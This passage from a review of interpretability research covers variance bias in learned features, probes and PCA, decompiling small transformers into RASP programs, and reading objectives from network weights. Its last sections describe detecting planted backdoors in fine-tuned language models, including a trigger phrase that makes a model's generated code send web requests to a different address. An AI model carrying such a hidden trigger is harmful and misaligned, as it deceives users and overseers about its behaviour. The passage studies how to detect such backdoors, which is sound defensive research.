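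In other tasks, the ranking of features by variance explained depended on the layer. For strings of nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance in the decoder, and the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder. For English sentences, the encoder's activations mostly reflected sentence structure, and the decoder's mostly reflected which nouns filled particular roles. Someone who examined only one layer could therefore get the ranking backwards. A noun's identity explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values and each value needs its own output.

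The clearest exception to the bias towards easy features came from experiments on images. The researchers trained two kinds of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. In ordinary convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, colour explained the most variance. Colour is the easiest of the three features, since any pixel of the object reveals it. In residual networks, which have extra connections that carry a layer's input past it, shape explained the most variance, even though these networks had learned colour first and shape last.

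The preference for shape weakened when the networks had to choose between two classes instead of ten, and it changed to a preference for colour and texture when the images also contained two irrelevant objects. In images with three objects, both kinds of network gave more variance to basic properties than to relations, such as whether two objects had the same colour. Most of these differences had faded by the last hidden layer. So a feature's simplicity helps predict its variance, but the architecture or the rest of the image can outweigh it.

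### Features the network could do without

In all these experiments the network had to report the hard feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had earlier studied networks that could use an easy feature instead. They trained image networks on labels that two properties predicted equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. A linear probe also decoded colour most easily from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. After training, the neglected property was sometimes harder to decode than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

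They then made the hard feature more reliable than the easy one. The input had 32 binary values, half encoding an easy feature and half a hard feature that required a parity-like computation. When the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time and the easy one 80%, the network still relied mainly on the easy one. Linear probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) tests this bias toward easy features on datasets with several noisy parity features. Its general explanation is that once an easier feature is enough to reduce the loss, training may never produce the harder one.

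When an analysis does not find a hard feature, the feature may be absent, or it may be present at low variance. The distinction matters for learned objectives because several rules often fit the same training data. The bias that leads a network to adopt the simplest rule also makes simple rules easy to see, so researchers may often find the right objective by looking at what stands out. They are most likely to be misled when the network has learned both a simple rule and a complex one, because the simple rule can look like the whole explanation.

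### Which readers low variance misleads

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, without using labels. It works poorly on the parity network. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components, the network still output the easy feature with perfect accuracy, but its accuracy on parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two components showed two clusters that matched the easy feature and did not reveal parity. Each additional easy feature moved parity to a later component, from the third with one easy feature to the fifth or sixth with three or four. A t-SNE plot, which tries to keep similar activations close together, showed parity more clearly, but with four easy features it was also hard to interpret without labels.

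Barez and colleagues report that PCA also performed worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, in recent benchmarks of detecting and steering concepts in language models. They attribute this partly to PCA's reliance on variance and partly to its requirement that all directions be perpendicular.

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks without matching up their units. A researcher measures the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. In the parity network, a difference in the easy feature adds about ten times as much squared distance as a difference in parity, so the comparison mostly reflects the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks computing the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network computing only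 easy ones. Cosine distance, which ignores the length of the activation vectors, gave similar results.

Hard features also vary more between training runs. Hermann and Lampinen measured a similarity of 0.624 between networks trained separately to recognise shape and 0.408 between networks trained to recognise texture, the harder property. Two untrained networks scored 0.619. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives part of the explanation for linear networks. Similarity analysis tracks what a network computes only if the constraints on its solution allow just one pattern of similarities, and many solutions to the same task are not constrained this way.

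Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. They reason that a harder task leaves fewer possible solutions, and they prove that minimal networks which solve a sufficiently hard task must resemble each other, down to individual units. In their theorem, if two networks' activations match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, at least a fraction m/d of the units must correspond, where m is the number of units the task requires in a layer and d is the layer's width. This fraction is tiny when a wide layer is used for a small task. The parity network had 64 units in its last hidden layer and only two outputs, so the theorem guarantees very little about it. The disagreement is therefore about whether large trained models are closer to the minimal networks or to the parity network, and neither set of results settles that.

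Lampinen and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders should share some of PCA's bias, because they are trained to reconstruct activations with a small squared error, and high-variance features contribute most to that error. They did not test this on their networks. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a related problem with continuous features, such as a position on a circle. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error slightly by assigning more and more directions to small arcs of the circle, possibly at the expense of rarer features.

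A high overall score can hide such omissions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 93.28% of the variance in the activations of one middle layer of Pythia-160M. In untrained copies of the model, the largest direction in that layer accounted for about 4%. An autoencoder that reproduced only this one direction in the trained model would explain 93% of the variance while missing everything else.

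Low variance alone does not stop a labelled linear probe from detecting a feature. The probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes are along the best direction, relative to the other variation along that direction. Even very large variation in other directions is harmless if the probe's weights can exclude it. With few examples, though, the probe may not find the right direction, and the usual penalty on large weights makes a low-variance feature harder to fit, because amplifying a small signal takes large weights.

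A probe trained on labels can also mislead if the labels are ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of finished networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, and nonlinear classifiers did so as much as linear ones. Someone training a probe to detect a complex objective could instead get a detector for a simple property that happens to accompany it.

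### Variance and function in larger models

The two-feature experiments used small networks and artificial data. Lampinen and colleagues cite a more realistic study by Fel and colleagues (2024), which examined image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It found that simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more to the network's decisions. Recent work on language models tests a narrower claim, that variance is a poor guide to what a model uses.

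Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions in the final layer of GPT-2 held 90% of the variance but had almost no effect on its predictions. Quemy shifted the activations by the same distance along different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.12 nats (a unit of information) along the eight highest-variance directions, 0.56 along eight random ones and 6.0 along the eight to which the output was most sensitive. This differs from the parity network, where the high-variance direction was important to the computation but hid something else.

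The GPT-2 result did not hold in every model. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions seriously damaged predictions, about as much as keeping only the 32 that most affected the output. Quemy concludes that where variance concentrates is an incidental result of a model's architecture. It may also depend on model size, since one direction dominated the middle layers of Pythia-160M but no layer of Pythia-70M.

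Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports that in Mistral 7B the 128 highest-variance directions overlapped by only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer. Two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so variance was close to useless for choosing directions here, though not systematically misleading.

Supervised probes can find low-variance features in such models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the direction that a probe used to separate true from false statements accounted for 0.49% of the variance on one task and 29.30% on another. A search based on variance would probably have missed the truth direction on the first task but might have found it on the second.

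Researchers can also select directions by their effect on the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by estimating which words each direction made the model more likely to produce, now or later. Combinations of a few such directions accounted for at most 10% of the activation variance. The researchers then split the model's internal vector for a concept, such as a sport it had chosen, into a part built from these directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they used it to substitute a different concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size using the remainder. Because the method chooses directions for their connection to words, it suits concepts the model can name and could miss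 an objective that never makes particular words more likely.

Small signals can matter in agents too. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studied a recurrent network that controlled where an agent stopped. The sixth principal component explained only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it reduced performance on trials without a cue by 93%.

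Interventions like these can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose what to change using PCA, clustering or regression. *Representation biases* warns of a streetlight effect, in which a field studies the signals that are easiest to detect. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask another's contribution, so that the first seems to be the only cause. Rescaling every direction to equal variance would amplify noise, so it is not a simple remedy. In the parity network, for example, at most two of the 64 dimensions in the last hidden layer can affect the outputs.

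The follow-up also gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how little the form of a representation may reveal. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so each intermediate result is useful to the calculation but unreadable without the key. A network could in principle work with features that no simple probe can decode. Homomorphic encryption is slow, which may be one reason trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

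As a remedy, the paper recommends starting from a full account of the behaviour. A researcher who had found only the easy direction in the parity network could change it, see that the second output stayed the same, and conclude that they had missed something. This works because the network has only two outputs. Someone studying a language model would first need to know which behaviours to check.

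## Recovering whole algorithms from small trained networks

A small network trained on a single task is easier to study because the task defines everything the network is supposed to do. Researchers can try to recover the whole procedure it uses to turn inputs into answers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 28 such tasks, including sorting numbers and matching brackets, and tried to convert each network automatically into a short, readable program.

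### Turning a transformer into a program

A transformer processes a string of symbols called tokens. In each layer, attention heads give every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. A small feedforward network, the MLP, then transforms the result at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which later layers use as input.

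RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. Huang and colleagues' version has four main operations. "Select" scores how relevant each earlier position is, and "aggregate" averages a variable over positions according to those scores. An element-wise operation transforms variables at one position, and "project" turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens. A program starts with only two variables, the token at each position and the position's number.

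The researchers first rewrite the whole network in this language. Because the running total is a sum, they can split it into separate terms, one for each route information could have taken from the input. After one attention head, for example, the total contains the current token, the current position, an average of the tokens the head attended to and an average of their positions. Each term becomes a variable. A variable that holds averaged tokens has one entry per symbol of the alphabet, so a person can read it directly, which is rarely possible with a list of neurons.

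Layer normalisation does not fit this scheme because it divides the activations by their standard deviation, which depends on all the terms at once. The researchers replace the division with multiplication by a fixed number. The rewriting is therefore exact only for networks that behave the same after this replacement, and most of the results depend on this condition.

The rewritten program can be very long. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes a new copy of every variable and the MLP then doubles the total, so each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The number of lines grows even faster, because "select" compares variables in pairs. A one-layer network with four heads produces a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer one produces 16,201,616 lines.

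To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. A closed connection passes on a constant, so it carries no information about the input. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then split only the remaining connections into separate routes, which avoids writing out millions of lines.

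They then try to replace each remaining matrix with one from a library of simple matrices. The identity matrix, for example, matches a symbol with itself, and a shifted identity matches a position with the one before it. They also try to replace each MLP with a simple function, such as one that keeps only the largest entry of a list. Where nothing in the library fits, they simplify what the network learned and interpret it by hand.

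Finally, they count the conversion as a success if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs. On tasks with several output tokens, the two must agree on every token for an input to count as a match.

### The most frequent letter

One of the tasks was to report the most frequent letter in a string. The recovered program has three lines, paraphrased here:

1. frequencies = average of all tokens so far
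2. scores = 10,000 × frequencies, for letters only
3. answer = softmax(scores)

Suppose the string is "o b r o", with one marker before it and another after it that prompts the answer. Each of the six tokens is a list with a 1 in the entry for its own symbol and 0 everywhere else. Averaging the lists gives 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 each for "b", "r" and the two markers. Line 2 makes each letter's score proportional to its frequency and excludes the markers, which would otherwise tie with the letter in a one-letter string. The softmax in line 3 turns the scores into probabilities, and the large multiplier makes the probability of "o" close to 1.

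A one-layer network and a four-layer network both reduced to this program, although the four-layer network's full rewriting was nearly 290,000 times as long. The objective depends on every position in the string, but it is still easy to read because attention can average over all positions in one operation. Whether the architecture has a simple operation for computing an objective may therefore matter more than how many input positions the objective depends on.

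The program for copying a string without repeated tokens combines two simple steps. Each position first records the token before it. The network then finds the position whose recorded token matches the token it has just written, and outputs the token at that position. When copying "1 3 4 2", for example, after writing 3 it finds the position that recorded 3, which holds 4, and writes 4. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. The combination is easy to follow because the first step passes a list of tokens to the second.

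### Which tasks yielded short programs

Eleven of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and copying. The other 17 involved formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. In these tasks, the network had to report which symbols could come next. Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs.

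The researchers counted a network as generalising if it reached at least 90% accuracy at lengths of 101 to 150. Networks for eight of the algorithmic tasks generalised, and the researchers converted all eight into programs. They could not convert the networks for parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols, none of which generalised. Among the formal languages, they converted nine of the 14 networks that generalised and none of the three that did not.

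The table gives the lengths of some recovered programs. The lengths before pruning follow from the researchers' formula.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Lines before pruning | Lines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1 | 4 | 56 | 3 |
| Most frequent letter | 4 | 4 | 16,201,616 | 3 |
| More common of two bits | 1 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Brackets nested up to four deep | 1 | 2 | 32 | 4 |
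| Sorting | 1 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Copying without repeats | 2 | 1 | 132 | 7 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 4 | 1 | 18,500 | 7 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 2 | 2 | 440 | 20 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Counting from one number to another | 2 | 4 | 2,016 | 11 |

A program's length before pruning is a poor guide to its final length. On the interleaved task, in which the network receives three shuffled bit strings and reports the more common bit in each, the deeper network gave a shorter and more faithful program, which matched the network on 97% of inputs. The 20-line program matched on 92% after pruning, but substituting simple functions and matrices lowered this to 80%. The 11-line counting program similarly fell from 94% to 86%. In both cases, the most readable version was below the 90% standard.

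The bracket program shows how a network can count even though it can only average. The start marker occurs once, so its frequency is 1 divided by the number of tokens read. The program allows another opening bracket only if the frequency of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's frequency. The number of tokens cancels from both sides, so the test works for strings of any length.

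### Why networks that generalise are easier to convert

Researchers recovered programs from 17 of the 22 networks that generalised and from none of the six that did not. Zhou and colleagues (2024) had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. If they are right, the task explains both outcomes, because a task with no short program has no simple algorithm for the network to learn or for researchers to recover.

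The task does not fully explain why some networks are easier to read. For five of the tasks, Huang and colleagues also examined a network that failed to generalise. Two of the counting networks had the same architecture and differed only in the learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training. Both were 100% accurate at training lengths, but at lengths of 101 to 150 one scored 94.8% and the other 0%. The researchers could convert only the network that generalised, so the difference in legibility came from what each network had learned.

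Part of the correlation comes from the method. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those the network gets wrong, and erratic mistakes are hard to reproduce in a short program. The researchers tested this on six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but poor on long inputs, requiring a match only up to 50 tokens. Three became convertible, but the match for the other three stayed close to zero. In *Decompiling Transformers*, a web summary of the work, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues write that models which do not generalise "cannot be decompiled". That is too strong, since three such models could be converted on short inputs.

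Of the five networks that generalised but resisted conversion, three had a single layer with a single head. Their full programs would have been only about 20 lines long, so the exponential growth of the unpruned program does not explain the failures. One of the three was for brackets nested up to three deep, although the networks for depths of two, four and twelve all yielded programs. The conversion failed because no version with fixed scaling in place of layer normalisation matched the network well enough. That looks like a limitation of the method, at least for the bracket network. But when the researchers restored the normalisation and only pruned connections, most of the networks that had resisted conversion still needed a large share of their connections, so the normalisation was not the only obstacle to finding a small program.

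After 1,400 training steps, a snapshot of the copying network was 99.2% accurate at lengths of 51 to 100 and 81.0% at 101 to 150, but the researchers could not convert it. They could convert the finished network, which scored 99.1% on the longest inputs. A network can therefore behave almost correctly on inputs much longer than those it was trained on before researchers can read it with this method.

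Two of the failures are weak evidence about legibility because the networks had not fully learned their tasks. Even at training lengths, the addition network was right only 50% of the time and the parity network 93.9%. Copying with repeated symbols is a fairer test, since that network was perfect at training lengths but scored 0% on the longest inputs. On balance, the learned solution appears to be the main factor in legibility. The task limits which solutions are available, and the requirement for fixed scaling causes some additional failures.

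### Recurrent networks reverse the result

Earlier researchers worked with networks whose programs they already knew. Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, which compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, and others then trained networks to recover the program from those weights. Huang and colleagues point out that compiled transformers are built to mirror their programs. Recovering programs from them therefore does not establish that ordinary training produces anything similar.

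*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extracts Python programs from recurrent networks trained in the ordinary way. These networks read their input one item at a time and update a hidden state after each item. The paper's system, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly and groups that network's hidden states into clusters. It then labels each cluster with bits or integers and looks for formulas that reproduce the updates. In the network for binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which encoded the output digit and the carry. The resulting program adds digit by digit and carries the one, as people do on paper.

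MIPS recovered programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks on which at least one network reached 100% accuracy, so incomplete learning cannot explain the other 30. The experiment therefore tests more cleanly than the transformer study whether some objectives are harder to read than others.

Within families of similar tasks, MIPS could still recover linear rules as they grew longer, but it failed on three kinds of nonlinear rule after a small increase in size. It recovered the sum of the last k numbers, which is linear, for every k from 2 to 7. Among the nonlinear rules, it recovered the parity of the last two or three bits but not the last four, addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

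Some of these failures may be due to the search procedure. When hidden states encode bits, MIPS tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters. Three bits give eight clusters and 40,320 assignments, but four bits give 16 clusters and about 21 trillion. Computing the parity of the last four bits probably requires storing four bits. The parity of all the bits so far requires storing only one, and MIPS recovered that algorithm easily. Michaud and colleagues note that MIPS came close to succeeding on many of the tasks it failed.

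The two studies had opposite results on the same tasks. MIPS recovered parity and binary addition from recurrent networks but failed on all three majority tasks, because those networks tracked counts with continuous quantities and MIPS is designed for discrete states. In transformers, majority gave one of the shortest programs, while parity and addition gave none. A recurrent network can compute parity by flipping one stored bit each time it reads a 1, and a transformer can compute a majority by averaging. The comparison is imperfect because the transformers had not fully learned parity or addition, but it suggests that a task's legibility depends on whether the architecture can carry it out in a few steps and whether the language used to describe the network has names for those steps.

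### How many connections a task uses

A procedure should be easier to recover if it involves few parts of the network. Researchers measure how many it involves by looking for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that can still perform the task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, looked for circuits in transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

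The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many neurons and other small units as possible at their average values while keeping the model's error below a fixed level. They then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Both kinds of model did the same tasks, so how localized a computation is depends heavily on how the network was trained.

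Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The components that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 connections, and those that decide whether a list is nested have 283. Parts left out of the simplified account of the nested-list circuit add another 1,217.

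The researchers were optimistic that someone could find the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task, but doubted this for the other two. Without knowing the task, a person would have to trace connections outward from a component, and most of those would lead to unrelated computations. A circuit's legibility therefore depends on how many other connections its components have, as well as on its size.

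The circuit for nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, much like the bracket program from Huang and colleagues. In this model, the signal weakens as the text gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and a flat list for a nested one if an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Both errors occurred, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The bracket program avoids the error on long strings because it compares the signal with the frequency of the start marker, which falls at the same rate.

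*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained one at a time, which was not true of a dense model. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

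### Skills built from parts and skills without a place

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used parity to test whether a network can learn a compositional objective without being trained on its parts. The simple tasks were to compute the parity of one of four groups of four bits, and the composite task was to compute the parity of all 16 bits. When training included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one. None of another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

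A likely explanation is that the network computes the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in its second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task less often, in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. If this explanation is right, a network trained on a complex objective may contain simpler intermediate results that a probe could detect, because training could reach the objective only through them. The researchers inferred these intermediate steps from the speed of learning, not from the activations.

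The parts of an objective may share neurons even when they are clearly distinct. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite skills, then removed as many of the neurons that mattered least to one skill as that skill could tolerate. A little retraining could often restore some of the other skill too, so the two had evidently shared neurons. How much they shared varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks the skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one completely. Further training on one skill, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, made the network sparser and erased the other skill.

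The same study tried to locate Python skills within Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The researchers removed the parts that seemed least important for predicting Python code, then retrained the model on code. After moderate retraining, it did no better than a model with randomly chosen parts removed. This suggests that there was no distinct set of "Python neurons", although retraining may have rebuilt the skill from what was left. The researchers caution that a more sophisticated way of choosing what to remove might have worked better.

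When a skill is spread over many neurons, it is mainly a problem for people who study networks by examining or removing neurons. The conversion to RASP follows routes through the network and describes them in terms of tokens, so it doesn't require a computation to have its own neurons. The networks trained to find the most frequent letter had 256-dimensional activations, but the program recovered from them had only three lines.

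### Recognising a recovered algorithm

In all these studies, researchers chose the tasks and already had some idea of how to solve them. Huang and colleagues took their tasks from earlier research on transformers, in which theorists had already proposed programs for several of them. Their library of simple matrices includes one that matches every third position, which is what the task with three interleaved strings requires. Michaud and colleagues wrote their 62 tasks by hand, aiming for ones a recurrent network could solve. Gao and colleagues chose their three worked circuits because they looked simple.

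The 90% match does not require a known algorithm, but it shows only that a program imitates the network. Someone still has to recognise what the program's steps are for, which is far easier for sorting than for a rule nobody has thought of. Failures are even harder to interpret, because a network that no short program fits may be following a complicated rule or a simple one that the library cannot express. The success rates therefore apply to tasks with familiar solutions, and may overstate how often these methods would recover an unanticipated objective.

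## Reading objectives from weights

Researchers who recover the algorithms that networks learn usually analyze one network at a time. A weight-space method could be much faster. Researchers would train many networks on known tasks, train a reader model to predict each network's task from its weights, and then apply the reader to a network whose task is unknown. The weights and architecture together determine everything a network does, so they must contain the information the reader needs. How easily the reader can extract it depends largely on whether the networks all started from the same weights.

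### Two tasks and a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tried to read objectives from the weights of very simple networks. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two classes. In both tasks, the points came from a pair of bell-shaped clouds that a linear rule could separate, but the clouds' means and variances differed between tasks. They then used a second classifier to predict each network's task from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a reliable estimate, both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance.

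Rajcic and Søgaard attribute the failure to multiple realisability, the idea that very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Even a single network may contain several algorithms for it. They conclude that goals "do not have unique keys" in such networks, so most pairs of goals are indistinguishable. They acknowledge that the second classifier's biases might have caused the failure, but think this unlikely because the linear and nonlinear versions both failed.

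A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows how such a failure can arise. To compute x₁ + 2x₂, unit 1 can copy x₁ and unit 2 can copy x₂, with outgoing weights of 1 and 2. If the units swap both roles and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same thing. The task 2x₁ + x₂ also has two such arrangements.

| Network | Computes | Unit 1 copies | Unit 2 copies | Outgoing weights |
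|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ + 2x₂ | x₁ | x₂ | 1, 2 |
| A′ | x₁ + 2x₂ | x₂ | x₁ | 2, 1 |
| B | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁ | x₂ | 2, 1 |
| B′ | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₂ | x₁ | 1, 2 |

Averaging the weights of A and A′ gives the same result as averaging those of B and B′. A linear reader therefore gives the two tasks the same average score, so no threshold can separate the A networks from the B networks. Multiplying each network's two weight matrices separates them, giving (1, 2) for A and A′ and (2, 1) for B and B′. The product is the same within each pair because it adds up every route from an input to the output, whichever unit the route passes through.

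Larger networks have far more possible arrangements. Ten hidden units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and in a linear network the units can also be mixed in any reversible way, provided the next layer undoes the mixing. A nonlinear reader could in principle learn to multiply the matrices, but it would have at most 1,000 examples to learn from.

Rajcic and Søgaard do not give the depth or width of their networks, how they set the initial weights, or whether they did anything about these symmetries. Depth matters most because a network without hidden layers has no units to reorder, and networks that learned the same task would tend to end up with similar weights. The failure would then need another explanation, such as two tasks that were nearly the same. If the networks had hidden layers, the failure is unsurprising and is only weak evidence that nobody could read their goals.

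A larger experiment suggests that the number of examples was part of the problem. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained recurrent networks with about 5,000 parameters to recognise either strings containing only the letter "a" or such strings of even length. A transformer then had to tell from the weights which pattern a network had learned. Its mean squared error was 0.72 after training on 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000, with no special treatment of symmetries. The weights therefore did distinguish the two objectives, but an objective is still hard to read if choosing between two known candidates takes more than 100,000 examples.

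Rajcic and Søgaard also give an argument that does not depend on symmetry. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, if the yellow things in its maze happen to be cheese. Its goal is then partly a fact about its surroundings. Someone who could read the mouse's internals perfectly would find "yellow", and would need to know about the maze to call the goal "cheese".

### Readers that allow for symmetry

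*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* groups weight settings into equivalence classes. Each class contains all the settings that are related by a symmetry and produce the same function. Reordering a network's neurons keeps it in the same class, as do some changes of scale. For example, if a layer is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, doubling all the layer's incoming weights doesn't change the result. A good method for reading objectives from weights should give the same answer for every member of a class.

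Some researchers design the reader to ignore the order of a network's neurons, which has no meaning, for example by treating the network as a graph. Atkinson used a simpler method and showed the reader many reordered copies of each network. The networks were 60,000 image classifiers that started from the same pretrained model, with the last 400,000 of its 1.2 million weights reset at random. Each learned to pick out one of 1,000 kinds of object. A transformer that read the retrained weights included the right kind among its ten best guesses 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. When up to 400 reordered copies of each network were added, this rose to 86.2%, and the single best guess was right 71.3% of the time.

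Even then, the transformer must have relied partly on statistics of the weights that correlate with each kind of object, not only on what the classifiers computed. Atkinson scrambled the neurons in one layer of some classifiers without moving their connections to match, which ruins a classifier's behaviour but leaves the same collection of numbers in each layer. The transformer did worse on these classifiers, but still much better than chance. When classifiers had learned to recognise two kinds of object, the transformer's top ten predictions included at least one of them 56.0% of the time, but both only 8.1%.

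Another approach is to ignore how the weights are arranged and record how the network responds to chosen inputs. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved that if a network design has q parameters and uses only smooth (analytic) functions, the responses to almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to distinguish any two functions it can produce. With ReLUs, no finite number of inputs is enough, because a network with three hidden units can produce a bump narrow enough to fall between all of them.

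Recording hidden activations as well as outputs greatly reduces the number of inputs needed to recover a network's weights. In a fully connected network with suitable activation functions, one more input than the width of the widest layer is almost always enough. Because the researcher knows each layer's inputs and outputs, they can find the weights by solving linear equations. A network with the same layer sizes as Lampinen and colleagues' parity network requires 257 inputs with this method, compared with about 108,000 from outputs alone.

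Sarangi and colleagues used this idea in a reader called HiddenProbe, which learns which inputs to try and combines the hidden activations without regard to the order of the neurons. They tested it on networks that each store one small image in their weights. HiddenProbe identified the digit in 98.6% of the networks that stored handwritten digits, and the subject in 58.0% of those that stored colour photographs. ScaleGMN, which works directly on the weights and respects their symmetries, scored 96.6% and 38.8%. Each task had ten possible labels.

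Methods for reading larger models usually examine a single weight matrix. A common one multiplies the matrix by a few learned vectors and classifies the results. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, point out that this method can't distinguish two matrices if their difference maps all of those vectors to zero. Their method also measures how similar the matrix's rows are to one another and how similar its columns are. On fine-tuned image models, it could predict which classes a model had learned even from layers where the earlier method performed close to chance.

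### Changes from a shared starting model

Fine-tuning avoids most of the trouble with reordering. A fine-tuned model begins as a copy of its base model and usually stays close to it, so the 17th neuron in one still corresponds to the 17th neuron in the other. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves the change that training made:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

In a language model, a researcher can also link this change to specific words. The model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores possible next tokens by comparing its running total with those vectors. The researcher can compare a direction in ΔW with the same vectors to find the tokens whose scores it raises. The small networks in the earlier experiments had no token vectors, so this method would not work on them.

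Subtracting the base model's weights is not enough to isolate what one fine-tune learned, because different fine-tunes of a base model tend to strengthen some of the same directions. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight change acted on them. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score in harmless fine-tunes. The top-ranked token then belonged to the trigger, the phrase that sets off a planted behaviour, in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. Restoring all the examined weights to their base values left the behaviour almost intact, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than its main cause.

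### A one-page summary of a weight change

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could find and describe a planted rule from a summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights. The fine-tuned models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, that wrote code for web requests. Some had a planted rule. If the prompt contained a certain phrase, their code sent its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address in the task. Without the phrase, they wrote normal code.

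A fixed script turns each weight change into a page with two tables of 40 rows. For the first table, it takes each matrix that writes to the model's running total, splits its change into directions, and keeps the 16 strongest. It adds 32 directions from individual neurons in each layer, for 2,304 in all. It then finds the tokens that align best with each direction and lists the 40 that stand out most, giving less weight to tokens that are common in ordinary answers or that also stand out in harmless fine-tunes. This table covers only part of the change. In three models that Bulut checked, the 16 strongest directions accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP's output matrix in the median layer.

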